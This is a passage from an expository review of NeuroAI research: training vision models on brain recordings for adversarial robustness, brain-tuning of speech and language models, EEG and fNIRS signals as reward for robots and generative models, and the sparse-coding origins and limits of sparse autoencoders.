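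Recordings are noisy, and an animal can look at far fewer pictures than a network needs for training. Several teams therefore train a second network to predict the recordings and use its predictions as the target. Li and colleagues did not get the same benefit when they used the raw recordings. In these experiments, "brain data" usually means a network's cleaned-up estimate of how the brain would respond.

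### From mice to people

Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice while the mice viewed 5,100 grey photographs per session. They calculated how similar the responses to each pair of photographs were, using a measure close to CKA, and averaged the results over eight sessions. They then trained a network to match these similarities while it learned to sort small pictures into ten classes. With the strongest random noise added to the pictures, this network classified about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network.

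The team also measured the smallest adversarial change that fooled each network. Black is 0 and white is 1, and the figures are medians over 1,000 pictures:

| Training | Largest change to any pixel |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 |
| With similarities from another network | 0.0028 |
| With scrambled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| With mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training, no brain data | 0.029 |

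The mouse data raised the figure by 36%, but it had started very low. The network could still typically be fooled by a change of less than 0.0039, the gap between neighbouring grey levels in a standard digital picture.

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained a network with data from 458 neurons in two macaques. The neurons were in V1, the first area of the cortex to process sight. The network saw no damaged pictures in training. The team then tested it on pictures with 14 ordinary kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, rather than on adversarial attacks. It did better than an ordinary network on nine of the 14, though not on weather effects such as fog.

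The researchers also tested whether this method can transfer robustness from one system to another. They trained a network on damaged pictures, used it to generate artificial neural responses to clean pictures, and trained a second network on those responses. In most cases the second network was nearly as robust as the first. So the method can work when the source is robust in the right way, and the smaller benefit from monkey V1 is probably due to the recordings or the brain area they came from.

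Later experiments used recordings from higher visual areas. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, recorded from the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of six macaques and trained networks to match the recordings, using centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure similarity. Networks with more IT-like representations made choices more like people's and were also more robust to attacks designed using the networks' weights. The benefits carried over to pictures in a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the IT training data. This is a serious limit, because researchers can't record responses to every kind of object a network might be used to recognize.

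Shao and colleagues used fMRI scans of people instead. Their main results come from one person's responses to 9,841 photographs, and they found a similar pattern in three other people. They trained a separate network on data from each of seven areas along the ventral stream, the pathway for recognising objects, and attacked all the networks in several ways. Robustness generally increased from the early areas to the later ones and was highest for the temporal-occipital area. This could mean that the brain builds robustness step by step, but the scans of that area were also the cleanest and the easiest to predict, so better data may explain part of the increase.

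EEG recordings are the cheapest. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) used EEG from 10 people who had each viewed 16,540 photographs. The researchers trained 720 models, one for each combination of 24 network designs, 10 people and three random starting points, and attacked them with PGD and another strong method. The gains in robustness were modest. Models that predicted the EEG better also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 depending on the attack. The link was strongest for brain activity about a tenth of a second after the photograph appeared.

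Those correlations don't show that the EEG caused the gain. The designs differed in which layers they used to predict the EEG, and some choices of layer could have improved both prediction and robustness. A comparison with scrambled recordings is more informative.

### Scrambled recordings

Four of the teams also ran a shuffled control, in which they trained on the same brain data but scrambled which responses went with which pictures. Any gain that remains in this control must come from regularisation, the general benefit of a constraint that stops a network from relying too heavily on accidental details of its training set.

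| Recordings | Test | Gain with scrambled data |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex (Li and colleagues) | Adversarial attacks | About half of the gain with real data |
| Monkey V1 (Safarani and colleagues) | Blur, noise and other damage | None |
| Human fMRI (Shao and colleagues) | Adversarial attacks | None |
| Human EEG (Guo and colleagues) | Adversarial attacks | Some, but less than with real data |

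Guo and colleagues also tried random numbers in place of EEG, and these improved robustness as well. They call for research into which statistical properties of the signal produce the effect. Until someone identifies them, only the difference between the results with real and scrambled data is evidence that information from the brain helps. In the mouse experiment, that difference is 0.0004 (0.0034 − 0.0030), about a tenth of a grey level.

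The controls' results may differ for a technical reason. A network trained to predict scrambled responses can do no better on a new picture than predict each neuron's average response, which doesn't constrain how it processes images. Scrambled similarities still require the network to treat most pairs of pictures as unlike each other. That would explain why Li and colleagues' control helped and the monkey and fMRI controls did not, but it doesn't explain the EEG result.

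A shuffled control also can't show that the useful information had to come from a brain. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) noticed that the similarities from Li and colleagues' mouse data had a correlation of 0.83 with a simple measure of how similar the pictures' pixels were. They replaced the mouse data with a rule based on this pixel similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The target for two pictures was 1 if their pixel similarity was above 0.8, −1 if it was below −0.8, and 0 otherwise.

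Networks trained with this rule were about as robust as those trained on mouse data, against random noise and against the two kinds of attack where the mouse data had helped. Neither version helped against a third attack. The mouse recordings seem to have contributed little beyond the instruction to treat nearly identical pictures alike and all others as different. Li and colleagues found a useful training method, but engineers can now use it without mouse data.

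The pixel rule imitates early visual cortex, so it probably wouldn't replace recordings from later areas as easily. *Monkey upload* describes training on several stages of macaque visual cortex, partly because V1 is sensitive to slight changes in a picture. Shao and colleagues' fMRI experiment remains the best evidence that the content of the recordings matters, because its controls gave no benefit and the later areas helped most.

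### What the networks learn

Several researchers have suggested that brain data makes networks rely more on coarse shapes and less on fine texture, where adversarial changes can be hard to see. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the fMRI-trained networks by dividing the detail in pictures into bands, from coarse to fine, and measuring how much each network relied on each band. Robustness had a correlation of 0.98 with reliance on a middle band that people use to recognise objects, and 0.87 with reliance on the coarsest bands.

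They then trained new networks, without brain data, to rely on these bands by scrambling the other detail in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Networks that relied more on the middle band became less robust. Relying more on coarse detail helped only a little, even though these networks had shifted towards it much further than the fMRI-trained ones. Neither change made the networks' representations much more like the brain's.

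So a correlation of 0.98 was not evidence of a cause, which is a reason to be cautious about the weaker correlations in the EEG experiment. Shao and colleagues now suspect that the benefit comes from how the network arranges categories, with pictures in the same category closer together and easier to separate from the rest. If they can specify that arrangement, engineers may be able to train networks for it directly, without the scans.

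Brain similarity predicts robustness poorly among models in general. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) ran adversarial attacks on 118 vision models and compared the results with the models' Brain-Score ratings. Average similarity to neural recordings accounted for at most 13% of the differences in robustness.

Hoak and colleagues also had to drop seven models with a built-in simulation of V1, because their attack program, AutoAttack, could not run on them properly. Such a model can make the gradients that attackers rely on useless without making its answers any more stable, a problem called gradient masking. Hoak and colleagues say earlier reports may have overstated these models' robustness for this reason. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Shao and colleagues included AutoAttack in their 2024 tests, which makes their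 result more convincing.

### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer on altered pictures, has a much larger effect. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it raised the median change needed to fool a network from 0.0025 to 0.029. The mouse data achieved about 3% of that improvement:

(0.0034 − 0.0025) ÷ (0.029 − 0.0025) ≈ 0.03

Adversarial training also works on large photographs sorted into many categories. An adversarially trained Swin-L transformer correctly labels 79.7% of unaltered photographs from a 1,000-category test. It gets 62.3% right when an attack called AutoAttack can change each pixel by up to four of the 256 brightness levels. Ordinary networks fail almost completely under the same attack.

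Adversarial training with a three-step attack in each training step takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, whereas Li and colleagues' method took roughly twice as much. Adversarial training also tends to protect best against the kind of change used in training. Li and colleagues point out that a network trained against small changes to every pixel can be weak against large changes to a few. Their own network was not trained on any attacks, and its resistance improved under several ways of measuring the size of the change.

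That breadth is the best practical argument for brain data, but the improvements were small under every measure. Attias and colleagues' pixel rule also improved resistance to several kinds of damage without any recordings, though it performed worse than three widely used robust models.

### Are the brain's own neurons robust?

All this work assumes that the visual cortex would resist the same attacks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested the assumption by attacking a monkey's neurons. Nobody knows the "weights" of a monkey's brain, so they had to build a substitute:

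1. They fitted an adversarially trained network to predict the responses at 21 recording sites in IT cortex.
2. They used PGD to find small changes to photographs that should alter the predicted response at one site as much as possible.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures and recorded the real responses.
4. They retrained the model on those responses and repeated the process on six days.

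They defined each site's sensitivity as follows:

sensitivity = largest change in response ÷ normal spread of responses across pictures

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, as expected, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the sites and the adversarially trained networks is probably larger, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model and were still improving. The effect of the smallest image changes, which were smaller overall than turning a single pixel from black to white, grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. With somewhat larger changes, the team could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category, such as a dog, as strongly as to its most preferred category.

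Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, accept the measurements but not the conclusion that primate vision may be fragile. A system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not, because recognition depends on the combined activity of many cells, and an attack designed for one site may hardly affect the rest. They assume that the monkey still saw a dog, though the experiment did not test what it saw.

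They are right about the monkey, but their point raises a problem for training networks on brain recordings. If robustness depends on how the brain combines large numbers of cells, a few hundred recorded neurons may not capture it. Training a network to copy individual neurons could even pass the neurons' sensitivity on to the network. This may help explain why adversarial training, which works on the network's final answer, does so much better.

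### Do robust networks see as people do?

Recordings from macaques give mixed evidence for a related assumption, that robustness and human-like vision go together. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that adversarially trained networks predict V1 neurons better than ordinary networks do. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that nine adversarially trained networks were no closer than ordinary ones to macaque V4 and IT. The second paper measured similarity by whether the same pictures are easy or hard to tell apart for both a network and a brain.

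Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested behaviour. They took four of the most robust image classifiers and created pictures on which two of them would confidently disagree. A program searched through the inputs to an image generator for a picture x that minimised:

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

Here p₁ is the first classifier's probability for category A, such as a lion, and p₂ is the second's probability for category B, such as a race car. The sum is small only if both classifiers are confident in their conflicting answers. The team made 1,008 pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Ten people judged each picture.

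| What predicted a person's choice | Correct, % (chance is 50) |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on pictures designed to divide them | 48.6–51.3 |
| The same four, on pictures designed to divide other pairs | 64.6–72.0 |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all the pictures | 60.7–73.2 |
| The majority of other people | 85.0–86.8 (about 86 for all the pictures) |

The first row looks worse for the classifiers than it is, because the four scores had to average 50%. On each picture the two classifiers gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them had to match each person's choice. But the four scores did not have to be equal. If one classifier had divided up the categories as people do, it would have scored about 86% and the others much lower. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, no classifier did significantly better than chance.

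The results for the other 17 classifiers are easier to interpret, because the team did not use them to make the pictures. These classifiers matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers among them did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable for images close to its training photographs, and these pictures were far from them.

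Reznik and colleagues did not test networks trained on brain data. Dapello and colleagues found that such training can bring a network's choices closer to people's, which may be its more useful effect. Researchers could check this by showing brain-trained networks the same 1,008 pictures.

### What brain data adds

An engineer who needs a robust vision system today would gain too little from brain recordings to justify collecting them. Training on pixels alone can produce the same gain as data from mouse cortex, and random numbers can produce part of the gain from EEG. Adversarial training is also far more effective than the mouse data was. The case for recordings from the later visual areas is stronger because the fMRI controls show that the content of those recordings matters, but the evidence comes from small networks and few brains.

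Li and colleagues suggested in 2019 that brain data and adversarial training might work better together. A good test would train two networks adversarially, one with real recordings from a late visual area and the other with scrambled recordings, using equal computation for both. If the network with real recordings then resisted attacks better, or its answers matched people's more often on Reznik and colleagues' pictures, the brain data would have added something that engineers' existing methods don't provide.

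## Training experiments in language and reward: can brain signals steer a model?

In vision, researchers have used brain recordings mainly to make models more robust. Researchers working on language and robots use them in two other ways. Brain-tuning further trains an existing model to predict brain recordings, in the hope that it learns better representations. It aims at representational alignment, or similarity to the brain. Neural feedback uses a person's brain response to judge what a machine has just done. Its advocates hope it will help with value alignment, getting AI systems to do what people want.

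### Brain-tuning a speech model

Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, started with two speech models, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT. Each has 90 million weights and had learned to fill in missing stretches of sound from 960 hours of audio. The brain data came from people who lay in an fMRI scanner and listened to true stories from the podcast *The Moth Radio Hour*. Moussa and Toneva trained on the three people with the most data, who had each heard about 16 hours of stories. The procedure works as follows:

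1. The scanner takes an image of the brain every two seconds. The researchers pair each image with the last ten seconds of audio, because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity.
2. Software maps each person's brain onto a common template, so that a given position means roughly the same place in everyone. The researchers keep about 30,000 voxels from the areas that handle hearing and language.
3. The speech model processes the audio, and an extra output layer, the same for all three people, predicts the brain image from the model's representations.
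4. Gradient descent reduces the squared difference between the predicted and recorded images, one person at a time. It adjusts only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.6% of the model.

Neuroscientists gain most from brain-tuning. A brain-tuned model needed only a fifth as much data from a new person to predict that person's brain activity as well as the original model. With all the data, predictions improved by up to 50%. The brain-tuned models also did better on a separate dataset of 16 people who had listened to a different story.

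The benefit for AI is harder to judge. Moussa and Toneva tested the models on two tasks and describe the gains as semantic, but neither task requires understanding what is said. In one, a simple classifier uses the model's representations to identify which of 39 speech sounds occur in a clip. In the other, it sorts test sentences into three types that differ in their mix of sounds. The brain-tuned models never did worse than the originals, and the gains grew with the amount of brain data. With the full dataset, they matched a model tuned on features from Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model.

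That comparison matters because Llama 2 features are far cheaper to produce than brain data. The researchers built this baseline with nearly the same training procedure, replacing the brain images with Llama 2's internal representations. The brain data took about 48 hours of scanning (three people for 16 hours each), and scanner time typically costs hundreds of dollars an hour. Llama 2 can process the roughly 150,000 words in 16 hours of speech in minutes. Training on its features took about ten hours on two graphics processors, compared with six for brain-tuning, but the extra four hours cost very little. Engineers can also produce such features for any speech they can transcribe.

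An engineer therefore has no reason to use brain data that only matches this baseline. Still, 48 hours of noisy scans improved a speech model as much as a language model trained on two trillion tokens did, which is impressive. Both methods may have reached the limit of what such small models can learn from these stories. The tests on the two tasks also lacked a shuffled control, so part of the gain may come from extra training of any kind.

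### Removing what predicts the brain

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models to be bad at predicting brain activity and measured what other abilities the models lost. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, along with fMRI scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six reading Moth stories.

Each model gets two output layers. One continues the model's usual training in predicting words, and the other tries to predict the reader's brain activity from the model's representations. A trick called gradient reversal then flips the sign of the brain layer's training signal before it reaches the rest of the model:

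w ← w − η · (0.1 · ∂L_text/∂w − 10 · ∂L_brain/∂w)

The brain layer is continually trained to predict the scans, while the model is trained to change its representations to make this harder. L_brain is the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and recorded activity. The correlation is squared because a strong negative correlation also means the representations contain information about the brain that the model has to remove.

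This kind of adversarial training could damage a model regardless of its target. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained a "brain-preserving" control in the same way but scrambled the order of the scans, so there was no real link between text and brain activity to remove. They compared the two models only when the misaligned model predicted brain activity significantly worse than the control and the two did not differ significantly at predicting words. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, both conditions were met for six of the eight readers.

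The researchers then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning and reasoning. In one example, a classifier has to tell from the model's representations that "the cucumber was hurled" is correct and "the cucumber were hurled" is not. The brain-preserving models won significantly more often with BERT and Llama, whichever scans were used. With GPT-2, the result for *Harry Potter* just missed significance (p = 0.055), and the result for the Moth stories was inconsistent, because the training had removed less of the brain-related information. Counting wins doesn't measure how much ability the models lost.

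Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that activity in the brain's language areas depends on which words a person reads and how they fit together, so removing everything that predicts this activity from a model's representations also removes information about words and grammar. Removing whatever predicts another language model's activity might harm the model's language ability just as much. Without that comparison, the study shows that the brain-related part of a model's representations is useful for language, but not that engineers need brain data to produce it.

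The researchers also made brain-tuned versions by removing the gradient reversal. These beat the brain-preserving models in all six combinations of model and dataset, but the brain data wasn't the only difference, since the brain-preserving models had also gone through adversarial training. The brain-tuned versions were significantly better overall than the original pretrained models in four combinations, but not for BERT or GPT-2 trained on the *Harry Potter* scans. Those four improvements could partly reflect extra practice in predicting the stories' words. A model trained on scrambled scans without gradient reversal would have been a better control.

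### From ratings to brain signals

Developers mostly fit language models to people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, people can't give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score, but they can reliably say which of two answers is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score, r. In the usual version, the scores satisfy:

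probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a person should choose A about 73% of the time. The language model then generates answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Neural feedback would replace or supplement the person's choice. The best-known candidate is the error-related potential, a brief change in EEG voltage when someone notices a mistake, including one made by a robot. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) points out that people produce this signal involuntarily, so a robot could get feedback without interrupting anyone. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), earlier systems often reduced the signal to a yes-or-no indication of error, and many needed calibration for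 each user.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a simulated robot arm with seven joints learned to reach a target among obstacles. It learned faster when its reward included error signals decoded from human brain activity. But the comparison was with a sparse reward, which gives the robot very little to learn from. For a reaching task, an engineer can easily add a reward for moving closer to the target.

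### Reading a robot's performance from blood oxygen

A group at Tufts University has tried fNIRS, which is slower than EEG but tolerates movement better. Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) found in the group's first report, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, that a decoder could distinguish good from bad performance more accurately than chance, but most decoders worked poorly on new people and tasks.

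*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller results from the same experiment. Twenty-five people aged 19 to 27 wore a headband that measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain. They watched or controlled a robot arm moving a block, a spacecraft landing on the moon, or the game Flappy Bird. When they only watched, the machine sometimes performed badly by design. The decoder had to use five to seven seconds of brain data to tell whether the machine was performing well. In a harder version, it had to classify the performance as good, mediocre or terrible.

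The table gives F1 scores, which fall with both missed cases and false alarms. All rows except the first are averages over the six combinations of task and role (watching or controlling).

| Tested on | Two levels (chance 0.50) | Three levels (chance 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with a decoder trained only on that person | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A group of people who all supplied training data | 0.66 | 0.45 |
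| A new person | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| A new person, after calibration on 20% of their data | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The decoders performed at about chance on new people. Santaniello and colleagues report that calibration raised two-level scores by 17%, but that left them only slightly above chance, which is not very useful. Some decoders also estimated how far each action was from the best one. These did well on people in the training group but failed on new people, even after calibration.

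The scores in the first two rows may also be too high. Each stretch of brain data started only a second or two after the previous one, so neighbouring stretches overlapped. The researchers don't say whether they kept overlapping stretches from being divided between the training and test data. If they didn't, the scores could be inflated in the same way as some early results for language models.

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used existing recordings from 21 of the participants to train a simulated robot arm. Using the decoder's output to change the robot's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring clearly sped up learning. Using it to decide which past experiences to replay helped modestly. Adding it to the reward, the most obvious approach, had little or no effect.

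Random errors in the decoder's output reduced the benefit, which suggests that the robot was using real information. That information wasn't necessarily the person's opinion, because Santaniello and colleagues trained the decoder on labels that compared each action with the choices of programs that could already do the task well. They acknowledge that participants may have judged the robot differently. Where such programs exist, the robot could learn from the labels directly. Neural feedback would be useful for tasks that have no such programs, but the decoder would then have to work on a task it wasn't trained on.

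### A headset against a button

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to today's generative AI. Ten people each viewed 130 AI-generated images and answered whether they were satisfied with how well each one matched its prompt. The best decoder predicted their answers correctly 80.7% of the time from EEG recorded just before the button press. When the decoder predicts dissatisfaction, another model rewrites the prompt and the system makes a new image. This controls the image generator without training it, since its weights don't change.

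We can estimate how much such a signal tells a machine. If good and bad are equally common, and a rating is correct with probability p in both cases, it carries:

bits per rating = 1 + p · log₂p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A rating carries one bit if it is always right and none if it is no better than chance. The table uses the two-level fNIRS scores as accuracies and counts ten separate six-second stretches a minute. For button presses, it uses an assumed accuracy of 95% at the same pace. An EEG trial took about 28 seconds.

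| Source of the rating | Accuracy, % | Bits per rating | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press (assumed) | 95 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| fNIRS, decoder trained on that person | 79 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| fNIRS, decoder trained on a group | 66 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| fNIRS, new person after calibration | 55 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| EEG, satisfaction with images | 81 | 0.29 | 0.6 |

For a new user, the button provides about 100 times as much information per minute as the headband. The fNIRS figures are probably also too high, since a robot that is failing now was usually failing six seconds ago. In the EEG study, people pressed a button in every trial, and the decoder learned to predict those presses, which served as the correct answers. Each trial therefore yielded one bit from the button and 0.29 bits from the EEG.

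The calculation doesn't account for effort. People can watch a robot for longer than they can keep rating it, and a weak signal adds up if collecting it takes no effort. Zhang and colleagues also have in mind people with ALS, some of whom can't press a button at all. For them even 0.6 bits a minute could be useful, though an implanted speech decoder would let them say what is wrong with the picture.

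### Training on moral judgement

These signals mostly concern whether a robot made a mistake or a picture matched its prompt. Value alignment would need evidence about harder judgements, such as whether an action is cruel or unfair. Very few studies have trained models on brain recordings of people making moral, social or emotional judgements, and none has shown a convincing benefit.

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to steer language models with brain signals. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on fMRI scans, on written moral questions from a benchmark called ETHICS, or on both. The scans came from people who read short scenarios and rated how wrong the actions were. Adding the scans did not consistently improve the models' answers to the moral questions. Average accuracy rose from 79.0%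 to 80.6% for one model and fell from 64.1% to 52.9% for another, but repeated runs of the same model varied so widely that neither difference is strong evidence of an effect.

The training did not make the models more like the brain either. For the model that best matched brain activity, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.271 before fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on both sources. So the experiment couldn't test whether a model with more human-like representations of moral situations makes better judgements. Karpov and colleagues take the result as a sign that researchers need more data on moral reasoning. Their models were also small and already old in 2024, so a larger model might learn more from the same scans.

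Training on text may be an easier way to make a model similar to the brain. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that language models specialised in areas such as social thinking better predict activity in the matching brain regions. If ordinary text can produce this similarity, then making a model resemble the social brain is not in itself a reason to collect brain scans for training.

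### What brain data might add

The case for continuing is that behaviour reveals only part of what people value. Suppose the answer a rater prefers is always both more accurate and more polite than the alternative. A reward model that learned to prefer accuracy and one that learned to prefer politeness would both fit the ratings perfectly, but they would disagree when the AI system produced a polite falsehood. If brain recordings showed what the rater was responding to, they could rule out the wrong model and so constrain how the system generalises to cases the ratings don't cover.

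Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, develops this idea under the name "reinforcement learning from human brain". Maël Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, proposes that the language model should maximise the average of:

r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer and r is the ordinary reward score. B is a signal from brain areas involved in judging value, and α sets its weight. The last term penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In that term, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the answer. Donoso also suggests using brain signals of confidence to give more weight to ratings that people are sure about. He argues that adding EEG to a rating session would cost little, but he has not tested the method.

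Donoso accepts that brain data is worth using only when it is cheaper than behavioural data or when behaviour can't reveal the information. In the example above, behaviour can reveal it, because a researcher could show the rater an accurate but rude answer next to a polite falsehood and ask which is better. The case for brain data is stronger when people can't explain their judgement or have a reason to hide it, but researchers then have no reliable answers for training and checking a decoder.

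Brain data also has gaps, because nobody can scan a person's response to every answer a language model might give. Donoso notes that another network would therefore have to predict B for new answers. That network could generalise wrongly, as a reward model can, and reinforcement learning would push the language model towards answers that exploit those mistakes. In vision, networks that predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons equally well differed greatly when researchers used them to design pictures to control those neurons.

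Better recordings would reduce the noise but might not make the signals easier to interpret. A brain area that responds to rewards may become more active because an answer is true, flattering, or insulting to someone the rater dislikes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* raises a similar objection in its introduction, noting that humans, whose brains it proposes to learn from, wage war. A model may need to represent greed and prejudice to understand people, but a reward based on the brain's immediate responses could teach the model to satisfy that greed and prejudice.

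Some of these responses are automatic, which Donoso considers an advantage because it makes them more objective than ratings. For value alignment, it may be a disadvantage. A smoker's brain can respond strongly to a cigarette the smoker has decided not to light, and a deliberate rating lets people overrule an impulse like that. Training on the impulse could produce an assistant that is hard to stop using, a complaint people already make about software that learns from clicks.

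Collecting brain signals also raises privacy concerns. People who rate answers for a living can't control what a headset records the way they control what they reveal by pressing a button. Brain recordings differ so much between individuals that removing names may not make them anonymous. The signals that Donoso wants to collect include measures of attention, effort and stress, so a company could use them to monitor its workers as well as to improve its model.

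## Borrowed methods: neuroscience techniques for inspecting AI models

Training models on brain recordings is expensive, and the gains so far have mostly been small. Using neuroscientists' methods costs much less, because AI researchers can apply them to a network without recording brain activity. The methods help with interpretability, the study of how a network produces its outputs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes two ways interpretability could help with value alignment. Researchers could find bad behaviour that tests of a model's answers miss, and they could trace it to its cause and correct it.

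### From the visual cortex to sparse autoencoders

One borrowed method began as a theory of vision. Some neuroscientists had proposed that the brain uses a sparse code, in which only a few cells out of many are active for any given scene. Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, tested this in 1996 in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. Their program describes a patch of a photograph as a sum of components φ, each multiplied by an activity a:

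patch ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ

It looks for the components and activities that minimise:

cost = Σ(patch − reconstruction)² + λ · Σ S(a)

The first term measures the error. The second is larger when activity is spread over many components, and λ sets its weight. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S, including the absolute value |a|, and got similar results.

A sparse coding model learned 192 components from patches of 16 × 16 pixels taken from ten landscape photographs, without using any brain recordings. Most of the components resembled short edges, each with its own position, tilt and scale, much like the edges that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly. Principal component analysis, a standard method without the sparsity term, produced components that spread across the whole patch and mostly did not resemble the patterns that any known cell responds to. The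 model did not explain complex cells, or why some simple cells respond more strongly to one direction of movement.

Language models pose a similar problem. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these patterns. Its encoder turns the model's activity x into a long list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activity as x̂. Training minimises:

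loss = Σ(x − x̂)² + λ · Σ|z|

This is Olshausen and Field's 1996 objective with S(a) = |a|, applied to a model's activity instead of pixels. The main change is speed, because an encoder calculates the feature activities in one step, while the 1996 program had to search for the best ones for each picture. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features.

The penalty helps separate overlapping features. Suppose a model has two units and three features, with patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the recorded activity is (3, 4). Both 3A + 4B and 5C reproduce it exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favors C. This is the right answer if features are rarely active together. If A and B always occurred together in these proportions, the autoencoder would wrongly merge them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)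 points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate features that always occur together.

Neuroscience deserves only part of the credit for this method. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), signal-processing engineers were also working on sparse descriptions in the 1990s. But the link to vision research is well documented. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field had already studied codes that, like those of sparse autoencoders, have more components than the input has dimensions.

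### How well sparse autoencoders work

Early sparse autoencoders found features for DNA sequences and legal language in small models, and developers later trained them on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes a search for patterns linked to success and failure in a robot's control model, using a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features trained on the model's internal activity during 500 task attempts.

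In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes that use sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's raw activity. They used 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on practice data and then tested it on new data. They chose a probe using autoencoder features for only 14 datasets, and including such probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. The autoencoder features also gave no average advantage when training examples were scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong.

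This is not very surprising, because an autoencoder loses some of the model's activity, while an ordinary probe can use all of it. The features can also mislead. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied on eight features, including one for materials used in scientific experiments.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders recover features that are known in advance. They made artificial activity with 100 dimensions by combining 3,200 features, about 20 at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. When all the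 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. In a similar check in 1996, Olshausen and Field's program recovered the known components, but it had far fewer to find.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These restricted versions scored nearly as well as normal ones on ease of interpretation (0.87 against 0.90) and detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The normal versions may still have learned something real, because the restricted ones could also learn. In one version, each feature's pattern had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. Such a pattern can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature unrelated to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6²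 = 1. But the scores aren't enough to establish that normal training found the model's own features.

The stronger argument for sparse autoencoders is that they don't need labels. Researchers can train a probe only for a concept they have already thought of. *Position* (2025) argues for using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts. A feature found this way is a hypothesis that researchers can test by other means.

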